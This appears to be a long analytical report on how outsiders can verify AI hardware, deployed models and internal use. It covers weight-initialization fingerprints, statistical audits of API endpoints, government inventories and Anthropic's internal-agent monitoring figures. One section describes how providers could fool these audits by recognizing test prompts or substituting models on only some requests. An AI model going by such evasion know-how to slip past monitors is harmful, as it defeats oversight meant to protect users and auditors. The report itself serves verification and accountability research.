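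DePue also ran unmodified PyTorch on real chips. He had recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which allowed a clean comparison. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he had selected from V4-Flash bit for bit, while an H100 reproduced none. The Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that another 16 rows correlated strongly with the B300's values and that training had partly changed the remaining eight. For V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. Changing the seed by one broke the matches.

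For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested. The Vietnamese news site Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* describes these matches as very highly correlated, so they may not all have been exact. DePue confirmed only V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips, and the evidence for the other four models comes from calculation.

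| Developer | Earlier model with a Hopper layout | Models with a Blackwell layout | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 152 |
| | | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
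| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and is probably K3 with further post-training, so the table shows at most five separate Blackwell initializations. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has mostly Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches a B200 or B300. The newest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun that DePue could read all have Hopper layouts. He found no Nvidia layout in LongCat-2.0, which fits developer Meituan's statement that it trained the model entirely on specialized AI chips.

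### The AMD alternative

DePue identified one other kind of hardware that could leave the same patterns. AMD's MI300X has 304 processors, but an operator can configure it to use only 148 or 152. DePue tried this on an MI300X and reproduced both Blackwell layouts.

He could rule out AMD for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips do some of the arithmetic slightly differently. Among the surviving weights, he found 377 for which the two produce different values. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's value and none matched AMD's.

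That test didn't settle the matter for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because someone would have had to configure the whole initializing cluster in the same unusual way. This argument is stronger for MiniMax-M3 than for the four models with the 152-processor layout, because an operator could get 152 simply by splitting each MI300X's 304 processors in half. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if companies that had been using Nvidia chips all switched to AMD chips in a configuration that matches Nvidia's next generation. Even if they did, the United States also restricts exports of these AMD chips to China.

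### From starting values to a training run

Generating a model's starting values takes a tiny fraction of the work of training it, so a developer could initialize a model on Blackwell chips and then move it to different hardware. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, so this is a real possibility for that model. Training on Huawei chips would leave no trace in a row that kept its Blackwell starting values. For the same reason, a Hopper layout in a model from Alibaba or Tencent doesn't prove that the company trained it without Blackwell chips. A developer would normally initialize a model on the cluster that will train it, so DePue's inference that Blackwell chips did at least much of the training is reasonable but unproven.

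The layout also contains no information about the number of chips. DePue estimated this separately, by dividing each model's approximate training compute by the speed of a Blackwell chip at 35% utilization. He assumed that training took two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The current version of his report gives these figures:

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most Blackwell chips |
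|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

The best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. Some press reports give higher numbers. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 in total. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* puts the cost of some clusters at $200 million to $300 million, while DePue's current figure for the largest is $150 million to $200 million. The higher numbers probably come from an earlier version, since The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* mentions a revision on November 12. The Vanguard also reports that the researchers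 are not confident in their chip counts.

DePue's calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. This is a weak test, because V3's published figures imply a utilization of about 35%, the value DePue assumed. Utilization on newer chips could be quite different.

### Where the chips were and who owned them

American officials had already accused two of the companies of using Blackwell chips, but in different places. In February 2026, a senior official said that DeepSeek's were probably in Inner Mongolia, a region of China, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s and used GB300s in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Neither accusation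 came with public technical evidence. DePue's results support the claim that both companies had access to Blackwell chips, but they can't show whether the officials were right about the locations, because a Blackwell chip in Malaysia produces the same starting values as one in China.

Both routes are plausible. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, and that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in the same period.

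Whether the companies broke the law depends partly on how they got access to the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies are currently allowed to rent Blackwell chips abroad, "as far as we can tell". Acquiring the chips can require a license, even outside China. Kasanmascheff points to Commerce Department guidance from May 2026, under which the license requirement can cover chips sent to a third country if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. DePue knew of no reported licenses for the four companies. To establish a violation, investigators would need evidence such as export records, invoices and rental contracts.

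### Outside checks and company responses

Other researchers can check DePue's result by downloading the same weights and renting the same types of chip. But nobody outside his group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November, according to an analysis by the website New Runtime that Soha cites. The public code at that time included data for five sets of weights, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. DePue offers reviewers his scripts and test outputs on request.

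He also says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he hasn't named, independently checked the findings. Both companies compete with the four Chinese companies, so a check by named researchers without that conflict of interest would be stronger evidence.

The Vanguard found no comment on the report from the companies it names. Nvidia and Moonshot also had not responded to requests for comment on Kratsios's accusation in July.

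### Models the method cannot read

Developers of closed models don't release their weights, so researchers have no starting values to examine. API users receive only outputs. Ríos and colleagues note that small numerical differences in outputs can help identify the hardware that runs a model, but a company may run a model on different chips from those it used for training.

The method also fails if a developer initializes its weights on ordinary processors (CPUs) and then copies them to the AI chips. A CPU fills in the values in an order that doesn't depend on how many processors a graphics chip has, so the weights start out the same whether the developer trains them on Hopper or Blackwell chips. Different software can also change the pattern. For example, *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* notes that TensorFlow, an alternative to PyTorch, lets developers choose between Philox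 and another generator.

A developer that wants to hide its hardware can therefore do so easily, especially now that DePue has published his approach. The official who spoke to Reuters in February expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its next model. If DeepSeek tried, it missed the starting values in V4-Flash and V4-Pro. DePue recovered no such pattern from another DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed the traces deliberately, but an ordinary change in its software or initialization could also have removed them.

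### An omission, but no known false statement

In his list of models, DePue notes that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 disclosed that they used H800s, but he notes no such disclosure for any of the six Blackwell models. If DePue is right, the four companies omitted a relevant fact about their hardware, although the American state laws don't require developers to name their chips. He did not show that any of them under-reported its hardware or made a false statement, because he did not compare the weights with any claim that the companies had used other chips.

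The same method could help expose a false statement. If a developer said it had used only Huawei chips from initialization onward, a Blackwell layout in the weights would contradict it. But Unemployment Labs acknowledges that H800s, H200s and the SXM model of the H100 all leave the same layout. This matters for DeepSeek-V3, because Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with export rules that barred sales of the H100 to China. DeepSeek says it used H800s, but SemiAnalysis believed it had H100s as well. V3's weights are consistent with either chip, so they can't show whether DeepSeek named the right one.

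## Can outsiders check which AI systems are in public use?

Outsiders can't see a closed model's initial weights, but anyone can buy answers from the model. The same is true of open-weight models that cloud companies run for customers who lack the hardware. A company can change the model behind a service without changing the name on its price list, so outsiders have to use the answers to work out which model is running.

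Companies have ordinary reasons to alter or replace the models they serve. Quantization, which stores a model's weights as less precise numbers, makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. Substituting a smaller model saves more money but changes the answers more.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

The basic test is to send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then check whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. A single pair of answers isn't enough, because a model's output is partly random and the same prompt can produce different answers. The tester has to compare the two distributions, meaning how often each possible answer comes up.

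Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Comparing only answers to the same prompt, the tester calculates:

MMD = average similarity among the reference answers + average similarity among the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

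Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers. If the service runs the same model, a reference answer and a service answer will also match at about 12 positions, and the total will be about zero. If they match at only 9, the total is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To judge whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the total, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If hardly any of the shuffles give a total of 6 or more, the two models probably differ.

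Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open models that they had altered, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model was 77.4%. The chance was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test always told unrelated models apart, but it distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

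In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the team could run its own reference copies. They flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity, an AI search company, failed on every model it offered, and its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that would alter the answers. One was Together AI, which Percy Liang co-founded. All of its endpoints passed, though the team says it shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

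A flagged endpoint doesn't prove that a company made a false statement. A company that sells access to "Llama 3 8B" may never have promised to run it at full precision, in which case it has only omitted a relevant fact.

### Cheaper tests for changes over time

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a reference copy of their closed models. A tester can instead compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, but this shows only whether the model has changed, so a service that had run the wrong model from the start would pass.

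Regular monitoring also has to be cheap. Some APIs return log probabilities for a model's most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these numbers. The numbers vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process many customers' requests together, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's price, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The cheaper test was also more accurate in trials on 290 altered versions of small models.

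Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one at xAI's 14. When they asked companies about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. These changes therefore remain unconfirmed, although the team used a strict threshold, counting a change only when the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

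In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for log probabilities when checking whether a model has changed. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, return log probabilities. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model should always choose its most probable token. But for a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny numerical variations on the server decide between them, and the answer keeps switching. Even a slight change to the model's weights usually breaks the tie and stops the switching.

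The researchers find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five prompts, then later send each prompt three more times. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times on a given prompt a quarter of the time, but on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best test that uses only the text of the answers.

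Researchers who monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On January 29, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. A tester who had not read the changelog might have reported this as a secret substitution.

None of these tests can identify the cause of a change. A new model, a revised hidden instruction and a different type of chip can all alter the answers. Chauvin and colleagues mention that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A test can therefore show that something changed on a certain date, but not whether the developer "substantially modified" the model and so must publish a new transparency report under the American state laws.

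### Providers that try to evade detection

Most of these trials assumed that the provider wasn't trying to fool anyone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well existing tests work against a provider that is. They trained text classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals, but these were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name works unless the provider has added a hidden instruction to give a different one.

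They also found that on smaller models, the MMD test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median of 77.4%, perhaps partly because it also covers watermarks and coarser quantization.

A provider can weaken the test further by using the cheaper model for only some requests. The MMD is proportional to the square of the share of requests substituted, so substituting on 20% of requests produces an MMD only 4% as large as substituting on all of them. The tester would need far more answers to detect it.

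Providers could also recognize test prompts and send them to the genuine model, as Baker and colleagues warned in their case for inspection. The cheapest tests are the easiest to recognize, since few customers send a single letter and ask for one token back. Chauvin and colleagues respond that treating test prompts differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Testers can also disguise their prompts as ordinary questions, which costs more but still very little for a newspaper or university.

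Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can certify what software they are running. Providers would have to install and use them, so outsiders can't adopt this solution on their own.

### Names that don't identify a model

Even an honest company may describe its models too vaguely for anyone to test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine developers with their own APIs disclose about changes after release. They used 29 questions, worth up to 37 points. The average score was 16.4 points, or 44.4%, and the scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The results show a steep drop from publishing safety information to connecting it with a particular model:

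| What the developer does | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Uses model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each general name points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders link an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. If a researcher finds that the API model behaves differently from the one described in the card, they can't tell whether the model has changed since the tests or OpenAI tested a different one.

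Anthropic is the developer that names the snapshot it evaluated, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Some dangerous-capability scores in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Customers also cannot confirm that the name in an API response matches the weights, hidden instructions and filters behind it.

DeepSeek's public release notes list ten releases under the general name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months, so results reported for "deepseek-chat" without a date could come from any of the ten. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

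The same model can also differ between companies. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that run models for customers, and only Together AI disclosed its quantization settings. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. Anyone relying on Anthropic's list during those 143 days would have missed a model that was still on sale.

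Better labels are technically possible. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from its files. Changing any part of a file changes the hash, so a researcher can record it during a test and request the same version later. But the researcher relies on Replicate to report the hash, and a dishonest host could return the old one while running something else. Hashes are most useful for exposing careless or unannounced changes by hosts that are basically honest.

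One author did all the scoring for *Silent Updates*. The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The scores also measure only what outsiders can see, so a low score doesn't show that a company changed its models secretly. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict or might restrict the testing needed to find out.

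### The model underneath Composer 2

A product with a new name can also be built on another company's model. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of coding software, launched a model called Composer 2. Cursor didn't mention in its announcement that it had built Composer 2 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer known as Fynn found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an API response within hours of Composer 2's launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Cursor confirmed the finding, and co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving out the base model "a miss" and promised to name it next time. Moonshot said that Cursor used the model under an authorized commercial arrangement, so the complaint was about disclosure, not theft.

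*Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into Moonshot's base model. If so, Cursor's own training took roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot's. An outsider who knew about the base but not this split could have underestimated the total by a factor of about four, while one who knew only about Cursor's training would have missed about a quarter of it.

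The discovery depended on a label that Cursor had forgotten or not bothered to hide. If the internal name had been neutral, developers could not have identified the model from it. A statistical comparison might still have pointed to Kimi, since Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to give similar answers. But Cursor's heavy additional training would have weakened the resemblance, and a tester would first have needed to think of comparing Cursor's model with Kimi.

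### Government inventories

Federal agencies in the United States must publish inventories of their AI uses. These inventories are much closer to complete lists than anything AI companies publish, and researchers have checked them in several ways. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier findings. One study found that roughly half or more of the agencies had not published the required inventories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 20 inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

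Lurie and colleagues looked for gaps by comparing the inventory with two more kinds of federal document: notices about databases of personal records, and requests to collect information from the public. An agency may describe a system in one of these and leave it out of the inventory. But the records have no shared identification numbers, and one document may describe a whole program where another lists each tool, so failing to find a match doesn't necessarily mean that the inventory omits a system.

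Das and colleagues instead compared the inventory with its earlier editions. It grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The 2024 edition has no identification numbers, so they matched entries by title and description. Software proposed the less obvious pairs, and a person reviewed them. They matched 1,332 entries between the 2024 and 2025 editions, leaving 801 from 2024 unmatched. The agencies may have retired, renamed, merged or split those systems.

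The matched entries gave clearer results, and anyone who kept the 2024 file can see exactly what was left out in 2025. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs described in detail the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the model's inputs. In 2025, it left those questions blank. It also left a question about personally identifiable information blank for all 159 entries that required an answer. A year earlier, it had answered that question for nearly all such entries.

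Some information disappeared because agencies reclassified their systems. Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those uses. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 directly to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. Das and colleagues did not count a blank as a loss when the rules no longer required an answer.

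The 3,611 entries also leave out much of the everyday use of commercial tools, which agencies now report in a separate file. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but agencies aren't asked what they use it for or what data they give it.

The Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses are exempt from the inventory. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The detector flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021, before chatbots were common. By early 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. In *Military Review*, a US Army journal, the detector flagged an average of 10% of each document.

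That is evidence of AI use in a publication from an exempt department, but it doesn't show that the Army runs an unlisted system. The journal publishes essays, and an essayist might have used an ordinary chatbot at home. The detector can also make mistakes, and the company that sells it helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest using such results to choose which sources to investigate further.

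Registers in other countries serve different purposes, which makes their gaps harder to interpret. Das and colleagues cite a comparison of British and Chinese registers, which found that, depending on its design, a register may inform the public, approve products before sale or help regulators coordinate. Where two registers cover the same country, researchers can look for systems that appear in only one. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) matches records from national and transnational registers in this way. A mismatch may indicate an omission, but the two registers may also have different rules about what to include.

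### How much people use each system

A test can establish that a model is available, but it doesn't measure how many people use it. Similarly, an inventory counts each system once, whether it handles a few forms a week or every claim an agency receives. The amount of use matters for compute because inference can take up much of a company's capacity.

Wan and colleagues found that companies publish few usage figures. A company can report from its own logs that coding makes up a large share of requests to its model without giving the total number of requests. Outsiders can't check that share, or a total if the company gave one, against the logs.

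A count of users is also a poor guide to how much computation a company uses. Suppose a company reports a billion weekly users of a model with 100 billion active parameters. If each user gets ten 1,000-token answers a week, generating them takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy roughly 33,000 H100s at 10% utilization. If each user gets 100 answers, the company needs about 330,000 H100s. The reported user count is the same in both cases, and neither estimate includes the computation needed to process users' prompts.

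Outsiders could use web traffic estimates to detect that a company had invented most of its chatbot's visitors. But these estimates count visits, each of which may involve one question or fifty, and they largely miss API requests. A programmer who uses Composer 2 in Cursor, for example, never visits Moonshot's website. Gateways such as OpenRouter can count requests and tokens directly, but only for customers who go through them, and large businesses often buy from a developer or cloud company instead. Revenue in audited accounts is a better check on claims about paying customers, although it leaves out free use and depends on prices that large customers negotiate privately.

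Outsiders can therefore do a lot to check which model a public service is running, but very little to check how much people use it. Their tests work best on open-weight models because anyone can run a reference copy. For closed models, the most practical improvement is the "trust but verify" approach, in which a company would name the exact snapshot it evaluated and announce each change, and outsiders would monitor the service for unannounced changes. A provider determined to cheat might still pass, which remains a reason to use inspectors. All of these tests also require a service that answers outsiders' prompts, so they can't check models that a company uses only in-house.

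## Can anyone without inside access check internal use of AI?

A company that uses a model only in-house doesn't need to list it for sale or offer an API for it, so outsiders can't send it test prompts and may not even know it exists. The model still needs chips, but it can run on the same chips that serve customers, and satellite images can't distinguish the two uses.

California officials receive summaries of the risks from internal use, but SB 53 keeps those summaries confidential. Outsiders therefore depend on rough estimates and what companies choose to publish, unless a company gives them access.

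### Estimating internal use by subtraction

The only estimate that outsiders can make for themselves works by subtraction:

internal use ≈ total capacity − capacity serving customers − capacity used for known training

Suppose outsiders estimate that a company has 1 million H100-equivalents and that 700,000 of them serve customers. Over the last 90 days, the company also trained a model it has since released, using about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilization, that run would have occupied about 100,000 H100s. That leaves about 200,000 H100-equivalents for everything else.

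The remainder would be minus 100,000, which is impossible, if the true total were 30% below the estimate, and 500,000 if it were 30% above. An error of 30% would not be unusual, since Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 ran from 29% below its middle estimate to 44% above. If the company reported using 100,000 H100-equivalents internally when it used 300,000, outsiders couldn't detect the difference by subtraction.

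The other two terms are also uncertain, because outsiders can't measure customer use and can subtract only the training runs they know about. An unreleased model's training therefore ends up in the remainder, along with experiments and idle chips.

Subtraction works better for a company that devotes most of its compute to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical breakdown in which 19% of a company's compute serves customers, 64% goes to research and development to make models more capable, and 7% is idle. If a company with a million H100-equivalents used 190,000 to serve customers and 100,000 to train the same released model, 710,000 would remain. Even if the true total were 30% lower, 410,000 would remain. Outsiders could then be confident that the company used a great deal of compute for its own purposes, but they would not know which purposes.

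Anthropic's accounts suggest a similar balance. In the first half of 2026, it spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. That was about two-thirds of its roughly $8.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses, if the two figures use the same definitions.

### What companies could report

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report directly on internal use. The paper counts a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" such as AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. Under that narrower definition, a company whose staff did all their research with its best public model would have nothing to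 report.

The proposal groups its questions into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what a company would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how the models relate to public ones; the share of internal inference that runs on them |
| Usage | The kinds of tasks; how long the models work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
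| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; how it has tested its safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses it prohibits; roughly how many employees have access |

The share of internal inference comes closest to a compute figure. The company would average it over the month before the report and could measure it in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens. But a share doesn't show how much inference the company runs. If a company expanded its internal inference from 10,000 chips to 100,000 and still ran 80% of it on these models, it would report the same share. The share also depends on the unit. If one model has ten times as many active parameters as another, it could produce a tenth of their combined tokens but use just over half of the FLOP.

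Charnock and colleagues would put four items first, and this share isn't among them. The four are the dangerous behaviors a company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, its safeguards, and expert review of changes to training. They also considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once, but gave this lower priority. Without that count, readers couldn't easily tell whether a report had left out a whole model.

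They are cautious about compute figures because a sudden shift toward internal use could reveal a company's research strategy and lead competitors to speed up their own work. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. A company would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. These reports would be separate from system cards, which might miss uses that didn't contribute to the model being released.

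Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, and that a company could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody could check. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. But evidence that a report on internal use was wrong would usually have to come from an employee or an auditor.

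### The figures Anthropic published

Anthropic published some information of this kind voluntarily in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI R&D its models perform, how well people can oversee its agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and how it allocates compute. The main figures, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, were:

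| Figure | Period | Records needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of AI R&D work | August | Samples of the work and the ratings Anthropic gave it |
| About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the most-used internal platform | August | The platform's logs |
| An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions | August | The monitor's logs |
| Safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI R&D | July 13–20 | Chip logs and a definition of safety work |
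| Safety work took about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven AI R&D | July 13–20 | The same, plus a definition of "AI-driven" |

The 6% is safety work's share of R&D compute, not of all the company's compute. If R&D took two-thirds of the total, safety work would have taken about 4% of it. Both compute shares come from a single week that Anthropic chose. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company considers them conservative and acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements.

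An outsider couldn't test any of the five figures directly, and estimates of total capacity are too imprecise to help. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents writes 50 tokens a second without pause, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. Together they would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 3,000 H100s at 10% utilization, not counting the text they read. That is about 0.25% of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If the real number were 300,000, the agents would use about 2.5%, far less than the error in Epoch's estimate.

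Outsiders can at least check whether the figures are consistent. Anthropic analyzed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If those came from 30,000 agents running continuously, each agent made one decision about every 80 seconds, which is plausible for software that writes code and waits for it to run.

A second monitoring system, which reviews the agents' work afterward, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today gives the rate as one or two per 1,000, so the system must review between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. A billion decisions a month is about 225 million a week, or between two and five per transcript, which is surprisingly few for agents doing long tasks. The second system may cover more agents than the first, Anthropic may divide long sessions into several transcripts, or Anthropic may have analyzed only some of August's decisions. An outsider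 can calculate this ratio but needs Anthropic's logs to explain it.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen far more of Anthropic's internal records. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in the company's February risk report and judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was its reliance on a survey about how staff used the model, because METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

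Anthropic later gave METR 11 weeks of access for a broader study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the data it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, spending over time on running agents, and internal analyses of how much AI helped. METR's researchers also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

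METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times. Benchmark scores alone grew an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

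Some of the evidence about Anthropic's pace of progress came from models that outsiders couldn't have tested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR plotted three recent unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump without changing its underlying rate of progress. The internal models' scores made that much harder to argue. Without those scores, outsiders had less basis for judging the pace of progress, even if every public model's score was correct.

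Inside access also showed that a single internal figure can be badly misleading. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR estimated an overall speed-up of only about twofold. The two figures can differ because faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, and because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI. If Anthropic had published only the employees' figure, readers could have greatly overestimated the acceleration.

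### A disagreement about the August risk report

Anthropic has set itself a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is reached when AI allows two years of research progress to happen in one. The company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors).

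METR received a private version of that report as well as the other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, the August report understated how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research.

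This falls short of proving that Anthropic made a false statement, because Anthropic had expressed a belief about a quantity that even METR, with months of data, could place only between 1.3 and 3. But an outsider who had read only the public version couldn't have raised the same objection with much confidence, because the most useful evidence was internal.

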